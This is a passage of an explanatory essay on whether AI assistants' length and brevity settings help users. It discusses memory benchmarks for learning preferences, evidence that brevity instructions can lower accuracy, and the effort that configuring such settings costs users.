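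Skills, the stored instructions an assistant uses for particular tasks, are another possible cause. In Mistral's assistant, an active skill takes precedence over custom instructions, so a skill for writing reports could override "be brief" without the user realising. OpenAI found GPT‑6 Astra more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in skills and other files, and advises developers to tell it that the user's instructions come first. It also suggests prompting the model to explain itself when a skill makes it pause or depart from what the user intended. The model then has to name the file, quote the instruction, and separate what the skill requires from its own interpretation. The explanation appears only in those cases, so it doesn't lengthen ordinary replies. A developer could ask for the same when a length setting and a request conflict, though a model's account of its own behaviour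 isn't always accurate.

ChatGPT users can also run a rough test by asking the same question in a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which uses no memories or custom instructions, and comparing the lengths of the answers. Answers vary between attempts, so they would need to repeat the test several times before attributing a difference to the setting.

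## Whether assistants can learn a length preference from past conversations

Someone has to write a standing length setting and think of its exceptions. If an assistant could work out from a user's reactions that they want short answers, the user wouldn't have to set anything.

Suppose the git developer gets three paragraphs on Monday and replies, "Just the command, please." On Thursday the developer asks how to rename a branch. To answer in one line, the assistant must have acquired the preference by recording that the developer wants bare commands, not only that they once undid a commit. It must then select the preference by finding the record and recognising that it applies to the new question. Finally, it must write a short reply. If it fails at any of these steps, it will send three paragraphs again.

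### Evidence in users' reactions

Learning from reactions is possible only if they show what people want. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model with a user's earlier feedback, states this assumption formally. If *R* is the user's satisfaction with an answer to a request, then

E[*R*(next answer) − *R*(previous answer) | the user's message is feedback] > 0

When people correct an assistant, they usually like the next answer better, so the difference between the two answers suggests what they prefer. This is only true on average, because the model may misunderstand the correction. A follow-up may also have nothing to do with the quality of the last answer. If the developer's next message had been "And how do I push it?", it would not have been evidence that three paragraphs were too many.

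Some evidence suggests that requests about length reveal a lasting preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with the responses they rated highly. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length. The relative priorities they reported in a survey added no detectable information about how much credit they gave, but the survey never asked about length, so a stated length preference could still be useful. Requests made later in the same conversation had no detectable link with that conversation's ratings, so an assistant may need several conversations to detect a preference.

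### MemPABench

*Why Bother Me Again?* introduced MemPABench in October 2026, a benchmark that tests all three steps over four months of simulated use. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash simulates four users based on characters from the American sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. The researchers changed the names and places so that a model couldn't rely on information about the shows from its training. A model that predicted the preferences from the altered profiles was right 46.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45.2% expected by chance.

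Each user has 14 interaction preferences, each with one setting for work and one for personal life. The verbosity preference can be Terse or Detailed. A Terse reply opens with the answer or next action, adds at most one supporting point and has no closing summary. A Detailed reply adds at least two kinds of support, such as background and a caveat. The verbosity preference therefore measures elaboration more than word count. Several other preferences also affect elaboration, including whether the assistant shows its reasoning and whether it presents one option or several.

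Each user had 99 sessions with the assistant. In 94 of them the assistant carried out tasks such as adding calendar entries and sending emails, and the user reacted to how it did them. The other five were scripted events in which a bad outcome led the user to change a preference. Users could complain about a reply but couldn't announce a preference unprompted. Two annotators read 112 of the sessions and judged that the reactions conveyed the preference in 99.3% of them.

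After the last session, the assistant got new tasks and had to choose a setting for each. The researchers tested GPT‑5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8‑27B, HY4‑Preview and DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash with four memory systems. In the first, a language model condensed old conversations into a file, which the assistant read in full each time. The other three stored memories and searched them for text similar to the user's latest message. One searched the raw messages, and the other two, the existing products Mem0 and MemOS, used language models to process memories first.

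| Memory | Correct settings, average over four models |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| File read in full | 59.2% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% |

Only the file clearly helped, raising accuracy by 9.6 percentage points over no memory, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 15.6. About half of this gain came from one user, whose accuracy rose by almost 20 points, compared with 4 to 10 for the others. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the test questions and not the users, so it doesn't indicate how well the file would work for people other than these four users.

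The gain was also smaller for preferences about how a reply reads, such as verbosity, than for preferences about what the assistant does, such as asking before it sends an email. The file raised accuracy from 56.6% to 62.9% on the first kind and from 40.3% to 54.3% on the second.

### Preferences that search doesn't find

The researchers examined what the models had read before choosing, to find out why three memory systems had so little effect. A usable preference appeared in the search results in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, and in the file in 60 of 111.

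A system could store the relevant information and still fail to retrieve it. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder from the assistant. When a similar decision came up, the search of raw messages returned the reminder but not the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other past events.

The assistant could miss the developer's preference in the same way. A search for text similar to "How do I rename a branch?" would probably find earlier messages about branches but miss "Just the command, please", which mentions neither git nor branches. A memory system could avoid this by storing style notes separately from subject notes and always loading the style notes. Reading the whole file would also work, though it takes up more of the prompt as it grows.

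Having a note in view did not guarantee a correct response either. The models scored 59%. They would have scored about 76% if they had followed the file's usable notes as reliably as a setting supplied directly and been right half the time otherwise. The 76% is a rough estimate from a sample, but the gap suggests that many of the notes were vague, out of date or about the wrong part of the user's life.

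In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the search problem by putting a sample of the user's history directly in the prompt. Their simulated users had 31 possible settings, including "Compact", for people with little tolerance for verbosity. Model judges rated how well the assistant's behaviour matched the preference on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the history raised the average score across four models by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose by 32% and Kimi K2's by only 4%. The group of preferences that includes Compact was among those with substantial gains.

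So models can pick up a preference from a relevant conversation in their context. The conversation history may not account for the whole improvement, because the accompanying prompt also told the model to infer the user's preferences and gave it different advice on interacting with the user.

Older models often needed such a prompt. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on everyday preferences, such as a dislike of jazz. When a restaurant question came ten turns after the user had stated a preference, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference only 7% of the time. A reminder to consider the user's preferences raised this to 91%, so the model still had access to the information. Even with the reminder, models had more trouble following preferences that users had only implied, for example by rejecting some of the assistant's suggestions.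 The test didn't cover length preferences.

### Preferences applied in the wrong context

A developer may want terse answers at work but detailed ones about their own tax return. MemPABench had 56 pairs of a user and a preference type, and in 18 of them the user's preference differed between work and personal contexts. The assistant got credit for one of these 18 only if it chose correctly in both contexts, which it did 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% with no memory.

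Neither figure is good. For a preference with two settings, choosing at random would give the right answer in both contexts a quarter of the time. The difference between the two figures is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 17.1 points worse with the file to 1.4 points better.

The evidence is firmer that the file made preferences spill over from one context to the other. The researchers counted how often the assistant chose the same setting for both contexts when that setting was right for only one and the model wouldn't normally have chosen it. This happened 26.9% of the time with the file and 6.0% with no memory. The interval for the difference is 10.2 to 31.9 points, and spillover was more common with the file for every user and every model.

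In one example, a user in a personal session asked the assistant to work on one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule. At work, the same user wanted all topics handled together, but three of the four models followed the general rule every time. A note that began "For personal tasks" might have prevented the mistake.

Misapplied preferences can also make the work worse. Yoon and colleagues tested stored style preferences in formal letters and had a model rate how fully each letter achieved its purpose. With preferences in memory, Gemini 3 Pro's average rating fell from 4.86 to 3.75 out of 5, while GPT‑5.2's hardly changed. All the models had trouble leaving out emojis and nicknames, possibly because they treated these preferences as simple wording instructions that applied everywhere. "Be brief" is just as simple and might be misapplied as easily, but the study didn't test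 length preferences.

Jang and colleagues adapt their "Apply" or "Suppress" check to inferred preferences by having the model label each past conversation before it answers. This could stop a preference about work from affecting the answer to a personal question. But one conversation can reveal several preferences, and the model can't use a single label to keep one and drop another.

Preferences can also change within one context, for example when a student becomes fluent in git and no longer wants explanations. For the 20 settings that changed during MemPABench, the assistant was right both before and after the change 25.4% of the time with the file and 11.2% without memory. The file helped with changes over time even though it made spillover worse.

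Finding the right conversations may not be enough for an assistant to detect that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether models could do this using multiple-choice questions. For 200 of these questions, the models received only the conversations about the old preference, the event that changed it and the new preference. GPT‑6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. The shortened history was typically only about 5,300 tokens long, so the models often failed to infer the change even from a short text containing all the evidence. HorizonBench isn't specific to length, and a change from long to short answers may be easier to detect than some of the changes it covers.

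### Choosing Terse and still writing too much

In MemPABench's last condition, the researchers gave the models the correct setting and its definition, so the models didn't have to learn it or search for it. They chose correctly 99% of the time. A judge model that couldn't see the choice scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the setting, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

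For 25 of the settings, replies succeeded in 95% of the cases where the model had chosen correctly. For the other five, the rate was only 60%:

| Setting | What the user wants | Success after a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | An answer without the reasoning | 38% |
| Terse | The answer and at most one supporting point | 50% |
| Iterative | Questions about missing details, one at a time | 61% |
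| Structured | Questions about all missing details at once | 74% |
| Low solution breadth | One recommendation with no alternatives | 77% |

Three of the five settings are meant to make the assistant say less. For these three, supplying the correct settings raised the share of correct choices from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that followed the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%. The exact percentage for Terse is uncertain because it comes from at most 96 replies.

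In one case, a simulated user with the file memory asked about the rules for buying equipment that costs more than $600. Qwen3.8‑27B correctly chose Terse and planned "one compact block, with at most one supporting note," but its reply began with the history and scope of the rules, listed six steps and ended with an extra warning. The user responded, "That is a lot of words for a simple policy."

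The models' usual habits probably explain much of this. When they had to choose a verbosity setting without memory, GPT‑5.6 Sol chose Detailed all 24 times and HY4‑Preview chose it 23 times. A "Terse" note can change that choice without changing how the model writes.

Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, found a similar gap between remembering users and giving them answers of the right length. Fifty simulated users each had ten sessions with five models and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether its length suited them. GPT‑5 had the best overall score (3.94) but came fourth on length (3.49), where Claude Sonnet 4 came first (3.95). Poor memory is unlikely to explain GPT‑5's length score, because 98% of what it inferred about its users was correct. The researchers attribute the score to long, comprehensive answers that showed knowledge but annoyed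 users who wanted brevity.

In LikeBench, the models' overall ratings mostly rose during the first three sessions and then fell as the conversations became harder. Over all ten sessions, GPT‑5's trend was flat and the other models' ratings declined slightly. Rahman and colleagues also had the models update a short summary of the user's preferences, including length, after every turn. This raised GPT‑5's overall score by 3% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2%, but didn't help the other three.

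Since current models keep to low word limits quite well, an assistant might do better to save a learned preference as a word limit. After several complaints about long git answers, it could save "For git commands, use at most 20 words" instead of "Prefers terse answers". None of these benchmarks tested this approach, and the assistant would have to infer the limit from complaints that rarely include a number.

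### Simulated users and model judges

None of these learning benchmarks observed real people using an assistant over time. Five of them relied on the following substitutes:

| Benchmark | Users | Judge of the replies | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemPABench | Gemini 3.8 Flash playing four people | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Annotators read samples of the sessions |
| PrefIx | GPT‑4.1 with 31 preference settings | The four tested models | Five volunteers rated 20 interactions |
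| LikeBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing 50 people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Researchers reviewed results for five users |
| PrefEval (Zhao and colleagues) | Written preferences and questions | Claude 3 Sonnet | Researchers checked 200 judgements and found 5% wrong |
| BenchPreS (Yoon and colleagues) | Ten invented profiles | DeepSeek‑R1 | Human labels agreed with 89% of 300 judgements |

Simulated users probably make learning look easier. MemPABench's users reacted clearly in almost every session, whereas real users often silently accept a poor answer, which gives an assistant nothing to learn from. MemPABench also drew the model's attention to the preference by requiring it to choose a setting before it acted, a step that ordinary chat assistants don't have.

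The benchmark may be too hard in another respect. MemPABench's users had to wait for something to react to before stating a preference, while real users can write "always keep it short" whenever they like. Its television characters may also have stronger or odder preferences than most people.

The 50% success rate for Terse depends on a model's judgment of whether a reply included too much, while MemPABench's 59.2% comes from checking the assistant's choices against the correct settings, which requires no model judge. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rescored 418 replies and broadly agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But two models can share a bias toward long answers, and only real users can say whether a reply was too long for them.

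### Preferences the user can't see

Even if assistants get better at learning preferences, the objection remains that users can't easily see what an assistant has inferred. If the assistant is wrong, the user sees only a series of unhelpful replies. The student might never learn that the assistant left out the warning about pushed commits because of a complaint months earlier about something else.

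Wrong inferences are common enough to matter, and they may affect some people more than others. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models were 48.9% accurate when a user's preferences fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when they were neutral, and 33.0% when they went against the stereotype. The models seem to have relied partly on stereotypes. If the same happens with length, an experienced engineer who likes full explanations could keep getting bare commands.

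Models also confused users' preferences with those of people the users mentioned. They identified the user's own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish them from someone else's. If a developer asks for a two-line summary because their manager hates long emails, an assistant could mistake this for the developer's own preference and limit all its later answers to two lines.

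The usual reply is that an assistant can write down its inferences and let the user correct them, which current products do to different degrees. Claude's users can edit or delete each remembered item, but ChatGPT's memory summary and list of sources can both be incomplete, so a user could check both and still not find out why an answer was short.

MemPABench gives some support for readable notes, since the one memory system that helped was a text file. A user who opened that file could have found the rule about doing one task at a time and added "for personal tasks only". Users couldn't edit the file in the study, so how much this would help is unknown. Editing would also help only people who open the file, and someone who never opens a settings page may not open a memory page either.

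An assistant may correctly record in its memory that a developer "prefers terse answers" and still write three paragraphs. The developer can't fix this by correcting the note, because the note is already accurate. They would have to replace it with an instruction the model follows more reliably, such as a word limit, and would then be setting the length themselves.

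## Whether a standing instruction to be brief lowers answer quality

An instruction to be brief may make a model's answers less accurate as well as shorter. The model may check less before it answers, or accept a mistaken assumption in the question because correcting it would take another sentence. Someone who picks a preset called "Efficient" probably expects the same answers in fewer words. That person has asked the model to leave things out, even if it sometimes leaves out too much, but hasn't asked for more errors.

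### Claude Code's word limits

In April 2026 Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief had probably made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes Claude Opus 4.7 as quite verbose, which makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling Claude to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail", and text between tool calls to 25 words. A tool call is a step such as reading a file or running a test, and the text between calls consists of remarks like "The test expects UTC, so I'll check the date parser next."

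Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the brevity instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic investigated by removing lines from the system prompt and testing the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

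The word limits can't explain most of the complaints. Anthropic traced the earlier ones to a lower default reasoning effort and a bug that deleted Claude's past reasoning, and had fixed both by 10 April. The case against the limits therefore rests on the evaluation, but Anthropic published little about it and didn't name it or give the number of runs. A company that runs enough evaluations will eventually see a score drop by chance, though this drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have been harmless in a different prompt.

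The exception for tasks that need more detail didn't prevent the loss, possibly because it covered only the final response. As worded, the 25-word limit applied to every remark, however complicated the step. Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the two limits, so it's unclear which one caused the loss.

The remarks an assistant writes between steps may help it work through a task. A language model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so a note that the test expects UTC can still guide an edit ten steps later. This is a hypothesis, and the remarks may add little, because Claude also reasons separately from its visible remarks and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation.

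### Tests of "caveman" style

Others have tested a more extreme form of brevity in Claude Code. Caveman is a popular set of instructions that makes an agent write in clipped fragments, and it is advertised as saving 65% of output tokens. Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, compared an agent's work on real software issues with and without it. *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), from the programming tools company JetBrains, reports a similar comparison on different tasks.

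| Test | Model | Paired tasks | Usual style | Caveman style | Output tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavaglione | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 | 93.5% solved | 90.2% solved | 14% |
| JetBrains | Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 82 | average score 0.326 | average score 0.311 | 8.5% |

The difference in quality was not statistically significant in either test. In Cavaglione's test, the agent solved 7 tasks only in its usual style and 4 only in caveman style. In the JetBrains test, caveman style scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. JetBrains concluded that the style did not measurably lower quality.

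But both tests were too small to rule out a loss like the one Anthropic found. About 12% of Cavaglione's tasks had a different outcome in the two styles. At that rate, a paired test would need roughly 1,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop. The JetBrains average fell by nearly 5% of its starting value, more than Anthropic's 3%, but a drop that size could easily occur by chance with 82 tasks.

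The savings were small because coding agents write mostly code and tool calls, which Caveman doesn't change. Only 13% of the usual output in Cavaglione's test was prose. The style may still have affected the work. On one task the caveman agent made 69 tool calls instead of 24 and edited a second file unnecessarily. Of the 79 tasks that the agent solved in both styles, only three had identical solutions. Cavaglione takes this as a sign that the style changes how the agent works, but didn't run the agent twice in the usual style to see how much its solutions vary anyway.

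### Questions with a false premise

The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions that assume something untrue. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, includes questions that treat satirical news stories as true. When asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, one model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri, citing a nonexistent confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

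The researchers tested 17 models on 876 such items in English, French and Spanish. About half of the items came with a neutral prompt, and the rest came with a prompt asking for an answer that was brief, concise or only a few words long. Three language models voted on whether each answer repeated the made-up information as fact.

With the brief prompts, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, and the largest drop was 20%. The 11 included GPT‑4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The other six, including GPT‑4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max, showed no significant effect. All 17 are old models that don't reason at length before answering.

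Giskard's explanation, given in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), is that models told to be brief lack the space to point out the false premise, explain it and give the right information. This may be part of the reason, but a model could pass by answering only that the event never happened or that it wasn't aware of it. "I know of no such plan" takes six words. Perhaps models treat "answer briefly" as an instruction to supply an answer, which makes them less likely to challenge the question. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

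Le Jeune and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, so the loss on ordinary questions is probably much smaller. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) measured the effect of adding "Please write as concisely as possible." to the system prompt. Averaged over the models tested, conciseness rose by 12 points and correctness fell by 1.7. The paper describes this as a favourable trade-off. Most people would probably agree for questions about git commands, but perhaps not for drug doses.

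### Limits that compete with the task

A constraint can also lower accuracy even when the model would have met it anyway. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had already solved, turned features of its correct answers into instructions, and gave it the tasks again with those instructions added. If the original solution had 80 words, the new prompt might ask for 80 words. Each task got five such constraints, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure.

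None of this should have made them harder, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91% of the tasks the second time, averaged over mathematics, multi-step questions and code. GPT‑4.1 mini solved 76% overall and 51% of the coding tasks.

Part of this loss comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, since a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. To check this, they gave six open models math problems in paraphrased prompts that were as long as the constrained ones but had no constraints. The models solved 93% to 98% of the problems with the paraphrase and 87% to 91% with the constraints, so the constraints themselves account for a loss of about 3 to 8 points.

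In failed attempts, the models also gave more attention, or weight in their internal calculations, to the constraints. This fits the idea that a limit competes with the task, but it doesn't establish the cause. Qi and colleagues found losses across the different types of constraint, not just length limits. *SciMIF* (2026) found that GPT‑5.2 and Qwen3.5 were generally more accurate on science questions without added output requirements. A user who saves "be brief" alongside a dozen other preferences may lose more from the whole list than from that one line.

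### Large models that did better when brief

Extra text can also introduce mistakes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. On 115 of them, small models did better than large ones. Hakim gave those problems to seven models again with word limits, such as 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by about 3 points.

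Brevity did not, however, narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension. Hakim suggests that longer answers helped there by connecting facts from different sentences. Both large and small models were less accurate when told to give only the final answer.

Hakim's choice of problems makes the result hard to apply to a standing setting. The large models had done unusually badly on these 115 problems, so almost any change to the prompt might have improved their results, and the experiment didn't include a different change for comparison. It also doesn't show how brevity would affect accuracy on the other 1,370 problems, which a standing setting would also cover. A gain of 26 points on 7.7% of problems adds 2 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of only 2.2 points on the rest would cancel it.

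### Shortening the answer and shortening the work

People who favour length settings can reply that brevity needn't affect the work behind an answer, because the model can reason for as long as it needs and then report the result in a sentence. OpenAI's verbosity parameter allows this because developers control reasoning separately.

Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether verbosity settings affect scores in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*. They had GPT‑5 answer 46 problems from South Korea's university entrance exam within hours of the exam's release, using every combination of four reasoning levels and three verbosity levels. Verbosity made almost no difference to the score, while raising the reasoning effort from minimal to high increased it from 82.6 to 100.

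Shortening the reasoning itself is riskier. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared many prompts that ask for shorter reasoning and found that accuracy depended mainly on the reasoning's length, whichever prompt was used. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that on hard coding tasks, most models' performance collapsed when they lost 10% of their reasoning steps. Hakim's prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so any reasoning the models did appeared in the answer, and a word limit shortened both.

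*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared different instructions on 24 coding tasks. Asking models to think deeply roughly doubled the length of their reasoning without making them more successful. Telling them to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop did no measurable harm when the task was clear. But in a follow-up with an ambiguous specification, agents with the efficiency instruction failed hidden tests in 3 of 5 runs, compared with none of 5 without it. The agents that failed hadn't read a requirements file in the project that would have resolved the ambiguity. Ten runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but it is easy to see how an agent that stops early could miss information it needs.

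The Claude Code case is harder to explain this way. Anthropic limited visible text and left Claude free to reason separately, yet performance still dropped on one evaluation. An agent's remarks between steps may be part of its work as well as reports on it, so limiting visible text may also limit the work. Anthropic's later Concise style for Claude Code is meant to shorten only the reporting.

Unrestricted reasoning may not help with subtle false premises either. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but had no statistical advantage with leading questions and subtle false premises. It doesn't report whether brief prompts made reasoning models worse, so it is unclear how much brevity harms them on these questions.

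The exam results also don't cover omissions, because each problem had a single number as its answer. With a Git question, though, a model with plenty of time to reason might work out that the student might already have pushed the commit, then leave this out to keep its answer to one line. An accuracy test would still mark the command as fully correct.

### Brevity instructions that users can't see

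Many people use an assistant with brevity instructions they didn't write. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the system prompts of eleven coding agents and found explicit instructions about verbosity in nine. OpenCode's prompt tells the model it must answer in fewer than four lines. A programmer who adds "be brief" to such a prompt is repeating an instruction the model already has.

Companies also change these instructions without telling users. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* argued that Anthropic should at least tell users when the system prompt has changed. Another user reported that brevity instructions remained after Anthropic withdrew one such line, and that "short and concise" made Claude skip rereading its source material. Those words weren't in the withdrawn line, so other instructions may have stayed in place. The user's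 workaround targeted five suspected problems at once, so its success doesn't show that brevity caused any of them.

A user is unlikely to notice a small loss of accuracy. If an assistant gets 87 tasks in 100 right instead of 90, the user sees a few more failures, which could have many causes. Anthropic missed a 3% drop during weeks of testing, and now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A user who types "keep answers short" into a settings page makes a similar change without any evaluation, and a label like "Concise" describes only the style of the answers.

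Users can specify what brevity shouldn't override. Weinberger and Hozez recommend that efficiency instructions still require an agent to look for evidence in the project when the specification is ambiguous. A chat user could write "Keep answers short, but tell me if my question assumes something false." The extra clause wouldn't lengthen most answers, though none of these studies tested whether it works.

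## Whether length settings shift work onto users

OpenAI introduced custom instructions in 2023 after hearing from users about the friction of starting every conversation afresh. A saved instruction such as "keep answers short" removes some of that friction, but users first have to notice that answers are the wrong length, find the control and put their preference into words. They also have to revise the instruction when their needs or the model change. Users who don't set a preference get the default length.

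### Noticing, finding, wording and revising

Readers easily notice when an answer is too long because they have to get past the excess, but they may think an answer that is too short is complete, as the student does with a bare git command.

Users also have to know that they can change how the assistant behaves. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 users did not know that the assistant was using memory. Awareness may have improved since. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 17 of 20 participants knew that ChatGPT personalised its answers, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Both studies were small and concerned memory, not length.

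Next, the user has to find the control. When custom instructions launched, a ChatGPT user on the web had to click their name, open Settings, choose Beta features and switch on custom instructions before the option appeared in the menu. Even professionals can struggle with this step. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied storage and server software, whose users are mostly system administrators. Depending on the program, between 17% and 49% of users' configuration problems were about finding or setting the right parameter. Those programs have hundreds of parameters, though, while ChatGPT has only a few.

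*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) describes writing preferences into prompts as burdensome for new users, who may know what they like without being able to express it. On OpenAI's forum, Pansuits asked for a ready-made mode in *Request for a "Concise Mode" Feature* and was advised to use custom instructions, such as "all answers should be the length of a tweet". This was good advice, since models follow concrete limits better than adjectives, but the user still had to write and test the instruction.

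Users often need to change their first setup. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people in the US and UK who had customised an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. About 70% had later changed their setup because they weren't happy with the result. One participant still couldn't stop the assistant from ending its paragraphs with offers of further help.

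A new model creates more work for users, because their existing length instructions may no longer suit it. This problem predates AI assistants. *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) summarises earlier research which found that one of the three most common reasons people customised software was to make a new version work like the previous one.

Typing "shorter, please" avoids most of these steps. The user is reacting to a bad answer they can already see, so they don't have to find a settings page or predict which future requests the instruction should cover. But they may have to repeat it in later conversations. Most of the people in the survey by Skjuve and colleagues had customised for practical reasons, including less repeated prompting and correction, and 79% reported better practical support as a result. All of them had chosen to customise, so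 their answers don't show whether the effort would be worthwhile for everyone else.

### The break-even point

In a hypothetical example, a user spends 300 seconds saving a good length instruction, including finding the page and trying out the wording, and 15 seconds correcting each answer of the wrong length. The default length is wrong for 30% of the user's requests, and the setting lowers this to 10%. Corrections take an average of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 seconds per request without the setting and 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 seconds with it. The setting saves 3 seconds per request, so the user recovers the setup time after 100 requests.

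More generally, if setup takes *S* seconds, a correction takes *c* seconds, and the setting lowers the share of wrong-length answers from *p* to *q*, the break-even point is

*S* / (*c*(*p* − *q*)) requests

By mid-2025, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is roughly 25 messages per user per week, so the average user would send about 100 in four weeks.

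Users vary widely around the average. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, up to February 2026. The table applies the invented times to the participants' real message counts, as if each person had saved a length setting before their first message.

| User | Messages in whole history | Net time saved |
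|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 150 | 2.5 minutes |
| Median | 427 | 16 minutes |
| Upper quartile | 1,203 | 55 minutes |

The upper-quartile user sent eight times as many messages as the lower-quartile user but would have saved 22 times as much time after setup, because both would have spent the same five minutes on it. Those five minutes would have used up two thirds of the lighter user's savings. The sample left out people with ten or fewer messages, who would have lost time overall.

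This calculation may be too favourable to settings, because a correction can last for the rest of a conversation. The histories average about six messages per conversation. If one correction fixed the length for all the remaining messages, 88% of conversations would need a correction with the default (1 − 0.7⁶) and 47% with the setting (1 − 0.9⁶). The setting would then save about 6 seconds per conversation and break even after roughly 290 messages. If corrections wear off after a few replies, the break-even point would be between 100 and 290 messages.

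Many people also won't bother to correct a long answer. If they skim past the excess in 5 seconds, the setting saves only 1 second per request, and they need 300 requests to recover the time they spent on it.

If an instruction needs regular revision, a light user may never save as much time as they spend on it. Suppose a new model makes the instruction out of date every three months, and rewriting it takes 100 seconds. Someone who sends two requests a week saves only 78 seconds in those three months. It makes sense for this person to ignore the setting, even though the default is wrong almost a third of the time.

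### Claude Code's effort default

Claude Code gives some evidence of what happens when a provider changes a default but lets users change it back, though the setting is reasoning effort, not answer length.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's earlier tests, medium was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change.

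Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a built-in selector to show people they could change the effort level, but most kept it at medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default. Users had told the company they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

Anthropic doesn't report how many people kept the medium setting, or why. Some may have preferred the speed, and others may not have connected the worse results with the setting. If Anthropic had treated unchanged settings as a sign of satisfaction, it would have concluded that medium suited most people. People might change a length setting more readily than this one, because it's easier to notice that an answer is too long than that a model has thought too little.

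ChatGPT's model menu had a similar history. Users had to choose a reasoning model themselves until GPT‑5 introduced automatic selection (9to5Mac, 2025). The share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the paid Plus plan. Willison (2025), quoting these figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took them as a sign of how few people had used the menu. Curiosity about the new model may account for part of the rise. Some users missed the menu, and within a day of the launch OpenAI was planning to let people choose again.

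### Who changes software settings

Older research on software gives very different estimates of how many people change settings. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, describes asking several hundred people to send in their settings file from an early version of Microsoft Word. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Autosave was off by default, so nearly everyone was working without it. In interviews, users said they assumed Microsoft had a good reason for turning it off. But a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as placeholders, and nobody ever supplied the real defaults.

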